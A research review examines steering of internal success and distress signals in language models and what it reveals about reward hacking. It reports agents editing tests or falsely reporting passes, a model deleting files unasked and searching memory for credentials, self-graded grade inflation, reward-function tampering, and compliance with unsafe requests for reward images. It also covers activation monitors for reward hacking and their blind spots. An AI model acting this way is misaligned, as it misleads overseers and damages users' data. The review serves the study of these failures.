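| Dose subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction (runs without cheating) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Part of the fall in cheating from 39% to 10% may therefore come from Qwen losing track of the problem. The last column does not measure false reports directly, because a reply can admit that a test failed without mentioning the contradiction.

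At the 0.5 dose, Qwen made false reports in 65% of runs, a higher rate than its cheating at 0.25. An evaluator who counted only cheating would miss this and choose the 0.5 dose. False reports are at least easier to catch, because anyone who reruns the tests will see the failure, whereas a test the agent has edited will pass.

Qwen may not have represented the test as passed. Subtracting task badness makes words such as "confirm" and "ready" more likely, so a large dose might make Qwen write them while other activations still represent the failure. Checking whether Qwen keeps repairing the code would help distinguish a changed representation from a change in wording, because an agent that represents the task as finished should stop. Strong steering against desperation also disrupted Qwen's recognition of failure, so the disruption is not unique to task badness. Steering with a random vector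 at the same dose would show how much of the disruption comes from perturbing the model in any direction.

### Why a solvable task could not reveal the fault

Fischl-Lanzoni's team also gave Qwen the original version of the task, in which the tests agree with each other. At the 0.5 dose, Qwen solved it in all 20 runs. But because a correct repair passes those tests, a model that always reports a pass would have been right in all of these runs.

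A better control would be a solvable task that includes a failure along the way. For example, an experimenter could plant two bugs in the invoice function, so that one test still fails after the agent fixes the first bug. An agent that recognises the failure will look for the second bug, while one that mistakes it for a pass will submit broken code.

General benchmarks also showed little sign of the problem. At the 0.5 dose, Qwen's score fell by 5.8 percentage points on school mathematics and 3.7 points on a broad exam, while its scores for following instructions and declining unanswerable questions held steady. These benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, so the model never has to respond to being told that its last attempt failed.

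Even without steering, a cheat seems to affect Qwen's internal signal much as a success would. After Qwen edited the tests, task badness fell from a peak of 6.5% of the residual stream's length to 0.8% over the final three turns, close to its level on the solvable task. In runs that kept failing honestly, it ended at 5.6%. The signal apparently depends on whether the tests pass, regardless of how the agent got them to pass. GPT-OSS also ended with lower task badness after cheating than after failing honestly. Gemma's task badness did not show this fall, but its runs ended too soon after the cheat to tell whether it would have.

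### A need that an agent can satisfy directly

Steering imposes a signal from outside. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether small reinforcement learning agents still learned their task when given an action that satisfied their needs directly. In a simple grid world, each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward was close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and 0 for failing.

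The agents also received a reward modelled on the relief of hunger. They had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grew slightly at every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The reward at each step was the fall in the total drive D:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D before the step − D after the step

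Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three needs, so D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate values of D cancel, and the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent can therefore earn at most 0.75 from its needs. Designers might expect such a bounded reward to be safe because an agent can gain so little by exploiting it.

In one set of 80 runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earns the full 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, ten steps later each need is 0.0625 and D is about 0.012. A second reset earns that 0.012, which only makes up for what the agent lost as its needs grew.

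Doing the task remains much more valuable. A typical shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. The agent can also reset its needs on the way. After discounting later rewards, Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46 in all 200 layouts checked. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75.

Even so, agents with the reset action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. In one setting of the first task, agents that could reset their needs did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, succeeding in 1 of 20 runs compared with 11 of 20.

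Unlike the behavior of Olds's rats, these agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than a random policy would have. They usually found the key (in 73% to 92% of episodes) but rarely opened the door (14% to 17%).

Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode, so it would collect most of the available relief without learning anything. These frequent small rewards might then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Training records fit this explanation. Of 77 runs that reached the goal but later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

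The experiment shows that an agent can fail to learn a task even when doing so earns more reward than satisfying its needs directly. Everitt and colleagues analyze what an agent has an incentive to do, and in this experiment the best policy would reset the agent's needs once or twice and still reach the goal.

The result is much weaker evidence about language models. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many skills, so it would not begin by acting at random. A deployed model with fixed weights would not learn from the reward at all. Metoyer also changed the reward rather than an agent's estimate of it. A similar problem might arise if developers trained a language model on both its own assessment of its work and a rare reward for success, but Metoyer calls this untested speculation.

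### Calm and destructive actions

Raising a positive signal can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes coding sessions in which the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files it wasn't asked to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut off real session records just before such an action, then steered the model as it continued them.

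Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less in its written reasoning and made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and perfectionist, cautious and analytical personalities had the opposite effects. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion readings were higher and negative readings lower before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. This suggests that the pattern also occurs without artificially strong signals.

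Anthropic calls the effects of the emotion vectors "somewhat unexpected" and suspects that positive ones make the model more likely to act immediately, while negative ones make it more likely to stop and consider the risks. For example, a calm invoice agent might correctly recognise that a folder contains old invoices and delete it without checking whether anyone still needs them. The reduced backtracking in Qwen3-8B at high value fits this pattern. Anthropic ran its emotion experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, where destructive actions were more of a problem than in the final version.

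This result seems to conflict with an earlier one, in which adding the "calm" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced reward hacking. Both could plausibly hold, since calm may reduce the pressure to cheat after repeated failures and also remove the hesitation that prevents a careless deletion. The models and vectors also differed, so testing both behaviours in one model with the same vectors would be more informative.

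A signal with negative associations can also restrain a model. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. The researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code, whose ten most similar emotion vectors were all negative, including "disgusted". Strengthening the feature made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the credential search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the search. In other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. If so, weakening a model's negative reactions might remove a safeguard in some situations.

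### Whether moderate doses avoid these harms

One response is to steer less strongly, since a dose of 0.25 also reduced cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues treat doses up to 0.25 as changing Qwen's behaviour without impairing it.

However, the failures in this experiment were obvious because the tool's output showed that the test had failed. A moderately steered agent might still miss a subtler fault, such as an untested bug that makes an invoice function sort one rare date format wrongly. Qwen also did not stop and explain after recognising the contradiction, although its instructions required it to.

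Unsteered models can also keep trying long after a failure is clear. Mythos Preview tried 847 times to work around a tool that returned no output. Its "frustrated" reading peaked early, its "desperate" reading rose gradually, and it labelled one attempt a "desperate hack". A model therefore needs to respond sensibly to failure as well as recognise it.

The safe range in Qwen is also narrow. Its mentions of the contradiction fell by almost half between doses of 0.25 and 0.375, and the limit may be different in other models. Even the moderate dose pushes task badness far outside its normal range. Without steering, task badness was near 1% of the residual stream's length on the solvable task and rose to about 6% before a cheat. Subtracting 25% from the 6% level takes it to about −19%, so the steered model is not in the state it would be in if its work were going well.

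Capping, the method Meek and colleagues used on their reward-hacking vector, would be a gentler alternative. With a limit of 4%, it would subtract about 2% at the peak and change nothing at other times. This might better preserve the model's ability to recognize failure, but such a small change might do little to prevent cheating.

### Awareness without the pressure

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues want models to notice failure without the pressure that comes with it. They split task badness into a mood part and a task part, and subtracting the mood part alone reduced cheating, which suggests this might be possible. But strong steering against desperation, which is itself an emotion, also disrupted Qwen's recognition of failure, so removing the mood part might remove some of that recognition too. Subtracting each part separately at the 0.5 dose, on a task with a second planted bug, would test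 this.

Training could also reduce the pressure. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that Gemma 3 27B often expressed intense frustration when they repeatedly rejected its answers. They obtained calmer answers by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as telling Gemma that solving a puzzle and proving it impossible were both wins. They then removed the reassurance and used DPO to train Gemma to prefer the calm answers to frustrated ones. After training on 280 pairs of answers, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and internal readings of negative emotion also fell. Gemma did no worse on mathematics or reasoning benchmarks, but these do not test whether it still recognises its own failed attempts.

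Jhaveri and colleagues measured both frustration and error correction in Gemma. To test error correction, they altered a step in a worked mathematics solution and counted how often the model corrected it. The table compares each trained version with the original. In the review exercises, Gemma had to find and fix a planted error.

| Training | Change in the frustration caused by rejection (0–10 scale) | Change in repairs (percentage points) |
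| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm solutions with review exercises | −1.78 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with review exercises | −1.20 | About the same |
| Calm solutions without review exercises | −1.18 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful character | −2.11 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure as normal | Similar reduction | −22.7 |

Practice at finding errors seems to have mattered more than a calm tone. The joyful version caught 24.5% of errors planted in complete solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. The version trained on documents about failure became worse at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. It marked 21% of correct solutions for repair, compared with 10% for the original, and repaired fewer real errors. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to make models as functionally happy as possible.

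Training on calm solutions with review exercises reduced frustration without harming error correction, but it did not clearly weaken the link between failure and misbehaviour. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure did, reducing the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection by 12.5 and 18.7 percentage points respectively, and error correction suffered most in these two versions. Jhaveri's team trained each of them only once, so it is uncertain whether weakening the link necessarily harms error correction.

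## Would a model seek the raised signal if it could control it?

When researchers steer a model, they control the signal themselves, as Olds controlled the shocks in his first experiment. In his lever box, the rat had to act to get the current. To learn whether a model pursues a signal of success, researchers likewise have to let it raise the signal by its own actions and see what it gives up to do so. The signal might be a training reward, a grade the model writes, or an internal state such as task badness, and a model that pursues one of these may not pursue the others.

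### When controlling the reward beats honest work

Africa and Ting prove that under certain conditions the best policy is always to manipulate the reward. Their agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the agent observes. They assume that one action always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the true state of the world, and that this action is always available. Honest actions bring an average of at most r_task, which is below 1. Then, for any state s,

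Q(s, manipulate) − Q(s, honest) ≥ 1 − r_task

Suppose honest work earns at most 0.7 per step and γ is 0.9. An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it works honestly for one step and manipulates from then on, it collects at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. The difference is 0.3 whatever the value of γ. If honest work earned 0.95, manipulating would still have an advantage of 0.05.

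The agent in this proof is certain that manipulation works, unlike the agent with the delusion box. The proof also requires manipulation to keep yielding reward, so it does not cover Metoyer's agents, which gained almost nothing from a second reset of their needs. The proof describes the best policy, which training may not find.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested whether training would lead two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to wirehead. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

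| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An external check |
| Honest | Yes | An external check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

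The 0.55 figure probably overstates the models' overconfidence. "Accuracy" for a summary meant its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores well below 1, so a model could grade itself fairly and still appear overconfident.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because honest work on such an ambiguous task has a low expected reward. This fits their formula, in which the advantage of manipulating grows as r_task falls. They found that Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and propose that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add together. But correct answers earned no extra reward in the Selfgrade condition, so Mistral may just have kept a skill that the training did not damage.

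These models learned to control their reward, but they may not have been pursuing it. Whenever a model happened to write a high grade, it received a high reward, and the training update made high grades more likely. On Turner's account, this produces a habit of writing high grades. An experimenter could test whether a trained model has only this habit by telling it that low grades now earn the most reward. A model that pursued reward would switch to low grades instead of continuing to write high ones out of habit.

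The experiment also doesn't show what happened inside the models. A model might write a grade of 1 while its internal estimate of success stays at 0.2, which would be misreporting. Its internal estimate might instead have risen along with the grade, so that it no longer reflects how well the model is doing. Reading a value axis before and after training would help distinguish these cases.

Taking the grade out of the reward may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades. Africa and Ting warn that a model could do this because it understands that its grades affect whether people trust or deploy it.

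### Rewriting the reward function

Training rewarded inflated grades directly, but an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Turner cites, tested whether models would tamper in a way that training had never rewarded. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks that offered increasing opportunity for gaming, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the models did so in fewer than 1% of trials. Neither retraining them on tasks where they did not game the score nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

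The models had never been rewarded for this particular act, so a habit of repeating it cannot explain why they did it. A broader habit, such as changing any file that prevents a good score, might explain it. But *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files the models altered were not used in their actual training, so the edits could not have earned them any reward. The review calls the sequence of tasks artificial and says it is an open question whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

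When training does reward tampering, models can learn it thoroughly. GPT-OSS, for example, learned to fake its test results. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a similar testbed, in which the model can write to the program that evaluates its code and replaces the checks with print statements that report a pass regardless of what the code does.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, moved from artificial sequences to realistic training. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues summarise its result as showing that reward hacking can generalise to broader misalignment. Pursuit of reward does not easily explain misbehaviour that earns no reward, but a more general change in the model's dispositions from learning to cheat could.

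A model can corrupt its reward without seeking reward. *Alignment Tampering* describes how training on human feedback can reinforce a model's unwanted biases, such as promoting a brand. This can happen even if the model does not detect that it is in training.

### Relief after cheating

After Qwen cheated on impossible coding tasks, task badness fell from 6.5% of the residual stream's length to 0.8%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that task badness peaked before it fell, in the turn after Qwen first edited the tests, while the model was reasoning about having changed files it was told to leave alone.

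The researchers worry that if cheating on such tasks both relieves the pressure and earns a reward, reinforcement learning could make a model more likely to cheat as its failures accumulate.

Part of this would happen even if the relief had no effect. The policy-gradient update makes an action more likely in the kind of situation where it earned reward. When Qwen edits the tests, high task badness is part of that situation, so training could turn it into a cue for cheating. This update does not depend on the later fall in task badness. To test whether relief adds anything, an experimenter could hold task badness at its peak after each cheat during training and leave the reward unchanged. If the model learned to cheat as quickly as it does without this intervention, the relief would not have mattered.

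Relief would matter directly if developers made it the reward, for example by rewarding an agent for each point that task badness fell from its peak. On Qwen's figures, the reward for a cheat would be 6.5 − 0.8 = 5.7. The reward for an honest failure from the same peak would be 6.5 − 5.6 = 0.9 if task badness ended at 5.6%, as it did when Qwen failed honestly. An honest solution from the same peak would get little more reward than a cheat, because task badness after a cheat ends near its level on the solvable task.

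Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues offer two speculative ideas. The first is a "pressure valve", in which developers could insert a ready-made cheat into the model's turn so that it can continue without the pressure. The second concerns inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. This may work because the instruction breaks the connection between pressure and cheating.

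### Training on a model's own confidence

Some researchers have already made a signal from within the model its only reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded language models for being confident in the words they wrote. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between those probabilities and an even spread:

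self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities, U gives every token the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61.

For each of 7,500 mathematics problems, the model wrote seven solutions. The training program made a solution more likely if its self-certainty was above the average for the seven. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training used no answer key. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, including its scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

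| Reward during training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Agreement with the correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and better in programming. The model could have raised its reward by writing predictable nonsense, but it became more accurate over the amount of training tested.

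Its solutions also became longer and more detailed, whereas steering models towards confidence made them write less and check less. This difference makes sense, because steering raises confidence whatever the model has written. In training, the model has to write text that makes it confident, and careful working can do that. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that detailed reasoning steps make the model more confident in its final answer.

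*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses agreement instead of confidence. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. The researchers expected this to work as long as the majority answer was better than a typical single answer.

### When confidence rises without accuracy

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 15 in six answers and 12 in the other four. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each answer of 15 and 0 for each answer of 12, so training makes 15 more common and the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1. Agreement therefore rises toward 100% whichever answer is right, but accuracy on this question rises from 60% toward 100% if the right answer is 15 and falls from 40% toward 0% if it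 is 12.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend this argument to rewards based on confidence. They argue that all such methods sharpen the preferences a model already has. The training helps when the model is initially more confident in correct answers, and it fails badly otherwise. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tried. The timing of the collapse depended more on what the model knew at the start than on the details of the training.

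The early gains therefore don't rule out a later collapse, since a short run like Zhao's may end before it happens. However, He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong, and that incorrect majority votes could still improve its reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works, and cites evidence that some reported gains come from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into the training data. So an improvement after training on confidence does not prove that confidence was a good guide.

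*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a case of collapse. After 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to unrelated problems. Because all its attempts at a problem agreed, each earned the full reward, which is close to wireheading in the classic sense. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model's working correctly reached 68.4 grams of sugar, but it then answered 0. The model could evidently still do the calculation, so training had disconnected its final answer from its working.

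Rewards for accurate confidence can also fail in the other direction, because an agent that never answers can be almost perfectly calibrated by always predicting failure. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) first trained a model to answer correctly, then trained it only to state its confidence accurately. The confidence reward rose while the responses shrank to almost nothing. In one response, the model gave its confidence as 0.003 and said it needed more context.

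Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call a related problem "confidence reward hacking", in which a model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, suppose a model loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, its expected loss is

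0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and receive no penalty. Adding a reward of 1 for each correct answer removes this incentive, because honest work then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Tan and colleagues give methods for building reward schemes that cannot be gamed this way, and these schemes resisted hacking in their experiments.

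Another remedy is to base the reward on something other than the model's confidence. He and colleagues tried self-verification, which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Performance kept improving without the collapse they had seen with the other methods.

In all of these experiments, the training program selected for a higher signal. None of them tested whether the trained model would try to raise its own confidence.

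### Inputs that models keep choosing

The Center for AI Safety came closer to testing this in April 2026 with "euphorics", inputs that researchers optimise until a model prefers them to almost anything else. Some of the euphorics in *AI Wellbeing* are text and others are images. To make the images, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the model's preference. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, reports that Qwen 2.5 VL 72B preferred one such image to the best natural image after about 75 of 500 steps. The finished images still look like static to a person, but the models described kittens, pandas, smiling faces and gardens.

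The researchers then mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions and had the models rank them. The euphoric images ranked above 97–100% of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured. This ranking is hard to interpret, because choosing that description only gives the model a sentence to read and doesn't cure cancer.

In the repeated-choice experiment, the model could learn from the consequences of choosing among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to "dysphoric" images, which the researchers had optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, the euphoric option made up 61% of choices by Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, 78% by Qwen 3 VL 32B and 82% by Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

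The Center for AI Safety's own summary of *AI Wellbeing* calls this "addiction-like behavior". The models did learn from experience which option to return to, as Llama did in the left-or-right game. But they had no other task to neglect, whereas Olds's rat stopped short of its food even after a day without eating. Giving the models a task, with points for solving problems and a limited number of turns, would show how much work a model will give up for another image.

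The researchers also tested whether the prospect of seeing the images affected compliance. Fortune (2026) reports that models became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse if they were promised further exposure. According to the guide, compliance with unsafe requests was highest when models were offered a euphoric image and lowest when they were threatened with a dysphoric one, but the effect was small, usually below 5 percentage points and rarely above 10. The lower compliance under threat is consistent with a wish to avoid the dysphoric image only if the image would have followed compliance, because a model threatened with it for refusing should have complied more often.

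Euphorics also changed measures that the researchers had not optimised them for. Models rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7, up from 5.3, and wrote more positively. The share of positive experiences in the researchers' wellbeing index rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused the models. The wellbeing measures rose together, which the researchers take as evidence that they reflect something in common.

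That common factor might be a state the models seek or a picture of something they like. If a model represents the static as pandas in a garden, it could choose the image for its contents and describe itself cheerfully because the contents are cheerful. An image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, which fits both explanations.

### Preferring an input and seeking a state

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that experiments of this kind fail to distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from similar things, such as preferences, judgements of value and role-play. Pleasant and unpleasant states motivate two kinds of action. Some actions change the world, as when someone who enjoys a blackberry crumble eats more of it. Others change the experience without changing its cause, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. Williams finds no test of the second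 kind of action in *AI Wellbeing*, the maze study by Han and colleagues or the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues.

The wellbeing researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models used it more often in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, although this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that the experiment cannot distinguish a model ending the conversation itself from a model ending its own representation of it. A model could also end a conversation and report unhappiness because it judges a request to be inappropriate.

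Williams adds that the researchers did not test the opposite action, one that gets a model more of what it likes. The repeated-choice experiment resembles such a test, since the models kept returning to the euphoric option. But it does not answer the larger objection, because choosing that option changed what the model saw, so the model could have been seeking the image rather than the raised signal.

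Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion representations for its own character, for the user and for people in a story. A model that sought to activate its "joy" representation could therefore do so by writing about a joyful stranger. If it pursued that activation for its own sake, its fiction might become more cheerful whenever it could choose the subject.

A painkiller test would give a model control over its own activations. The invoice agent, for example, could have two tools with meaningless names. One would subtract task badness for the next few turns, and the other would subtract a random vector of the same size. Neither would change the code or the tests. After trying both, an agent that sought relief should return to the first, perhaps even when each call used up one of its remaining submissions. The experimenter would have to rule out a simpler reason for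 returning, that the agent reads its own calmer or more confident writing and concludes that the tool helps with the work. Telling the agent exactly what both tools do would remove much of that confusion, but it would also encourage the agent to role-play an AI that seeks pleasure.

A complementary test would remove the model's preference direction. If the model chooses euphoric images because they activate that direction, it should then choose them less often. If it kept choosing them as often, the result would be hard to interpret, because Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices by steering along such a direction, yet Williams notes that removing it left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged.

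## How far steering can be trusted as evidence and as a safeguard

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, ran an experiment much like this painkiller test, and a control condition showed that the obvious interpretation of the result was wrong. They first fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had any internal states. They then steered the models with a vector for pain, built by contrasting sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger and other things easily confused with pain. Each model chose between two buttons, one of which was described as relieving its pain. That button switched the steering off in some trials and did nothing in others.

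When relief came with some harm, such as deleting the user's files, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 24–72% of trials after real relief and in 88–97% after the sham, much as a patient given a useless painkiller would keep asking for more. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap between real and sham relief was 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with random vectors, so it mostly reflected whether any steering was still running. When relief was free, the pain-steered model chose it less often (56%) than the unsteered model (86%). Tagliabue and colleagues note that Berg and Kaiser got a different result with a vector for unpleasant states in general: models given a tool to remove that vector used it.

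### What a steering result can establish

The researchers also tried 100 random directions on five harmful buttons that promised relief. The pain direction produced more harmful choices than 78 of them. An experimenter who compared it with only one random direction would therefore have had about a four in five chance of wrongly concluding that pain was special. The pain direction stood out more when the harmful button promised nothing. In each of four comparisons, at most 5 of the 100 random directions matched it.

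Even a specific effect may not reflect a preference. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered 32B model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. A coding agent steered towards task badness might name the test edit as both its best and its worst next step. That would suggest steering draws the agent to the edit without making the edit seem more valuable.

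Steering can also work on some inputs and backfire on others. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired texts used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average that lies 45 degrees from both, while the average of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) lies within 6 degrees of each. Researchers could check how similar the directions are across the 50 topics behind task badness before steering, which would be worthwhile because Qwen's largest changes in cheating each come from a single coding task.

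Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is another reason not to conclude much from the near-zero similarity between task badness and the value axis.

### Models that recover while researchers steer them

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability but began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on. It recovered like this in 3.8% of its replies, compared with less than 1% for each of the other models. Without steering, there were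 no restarts in 7,892 trials.

The study identified 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of Llama's replies that contained a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, so the features contribute to restarts but do not account for most of them. A prompt telling Llama to stop and return to the topic if it strayed raised the share to 31.7%.

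Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading the text already in the answer. When McKenzie's team gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself 7–13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. The steered model tried 2–3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those attempts.

A failed test in a coding agent's context could similarly return the agent to an accurate view of its work while an experimenter steers it towards expecting success. A null result might then mean only that the model recovered from the steering. However, the model may recover less often in the experiments on cheating, because a shift in confidence is harder to notice in text than a digression about body positions. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell harmful steering from helpful steering, so recovery could protect it from an attacker or undo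 a safeguard.

### Natural and artificial doses

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered only a single layer, which may have understated the natural signal's influence even though their doses were about ten times the natural rise in task badness. The pain experiments suggest that steering can also overstate a natural signal's influence. Tagliabue's team offered the 32B model a button that deleted the user's photos after 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it, which tends to raise the pain reading without steering. The model never pressed the button in 560 first choices after these conversations, but pressed it 75% of the time when steered.

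The steered result also held only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Most choices stayed close to normal at half the strength, and at one and a half times the strength they depended on which button came first. A model in a naturally low state might still choose something milder than deleting photos, but its behaviour under strong artificial steering is a poor guide to how often it would.

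The effects of small doses are hard to detect. A rough extrapolation from the larger doses suggests that the natural rise in task badness increases cheating from 41% to 48%. If so, an experimenter would need about 790 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An experimenter could instead record the signal throughout a run that ends in cheating, then impose the same readings on an honest run, turn by turn and in many layers. This would keep both the size and the timing of the change natural.

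### Reading the signal as a warning

A developer can also read the signal without changing it or the model's behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues found that internal readings of frustration and desperation in Gemma helped predict rule-breaking, but another model's rating of the frustration in Gemma's text did not. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Leon Bergen and co-authors in which probes detected hacks that monitors of written reasoning missed. Those probes were trained on examples of hacking, unlike the task badness vector.

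Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of each of three small models on ordinary instructions and another on the School of Reward Hacks dataset. They trained a monitor to tell the two versions apart, then tested it on versions trained on mixtures of the data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 is high only if a monitor catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so how early a monitor can warn of a hack may depend on the model. The monitor learned to recognise versions trained on School of Reward Hacks, not individual hacks, so it may partly respond to other effects of that training.

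Wilhelm's monitor averages its readings over the whole reasoning. Meek and colleagues found that their own readings were volatile shortly before a hack and considered whether the highest reading might be a better warning than the average. If 10 tokens have a reading of 0.95 and another 490 have a reading of 0.10, the average is 0.12, far below Wilhelm's alarm threshold of 0.5.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. Suppose 1% of runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 80% of these but flags 10% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 8 cheating runs and 99 honest ones. A monitor that tracks task badness would probably raise many false alarms in GPT-OSS, where task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs.

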